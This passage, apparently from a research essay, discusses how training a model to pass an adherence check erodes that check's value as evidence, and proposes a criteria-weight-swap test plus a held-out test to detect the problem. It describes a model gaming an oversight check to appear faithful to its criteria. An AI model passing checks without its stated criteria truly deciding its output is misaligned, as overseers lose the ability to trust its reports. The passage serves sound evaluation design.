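The same applies to the adherence check. A model trained to pass it will pass more often, and each pass will be weaker evidence that the criteria determined the verdict. A test that swaps the criteria's weights and checks whether the recommendation changes is harder to pass with vague wording, because a vague rule has no weights to swap. Developers could reward a model for responding correctly to such swaps, but they would then need a different test, kept out of training, to find out whether the training had worked.
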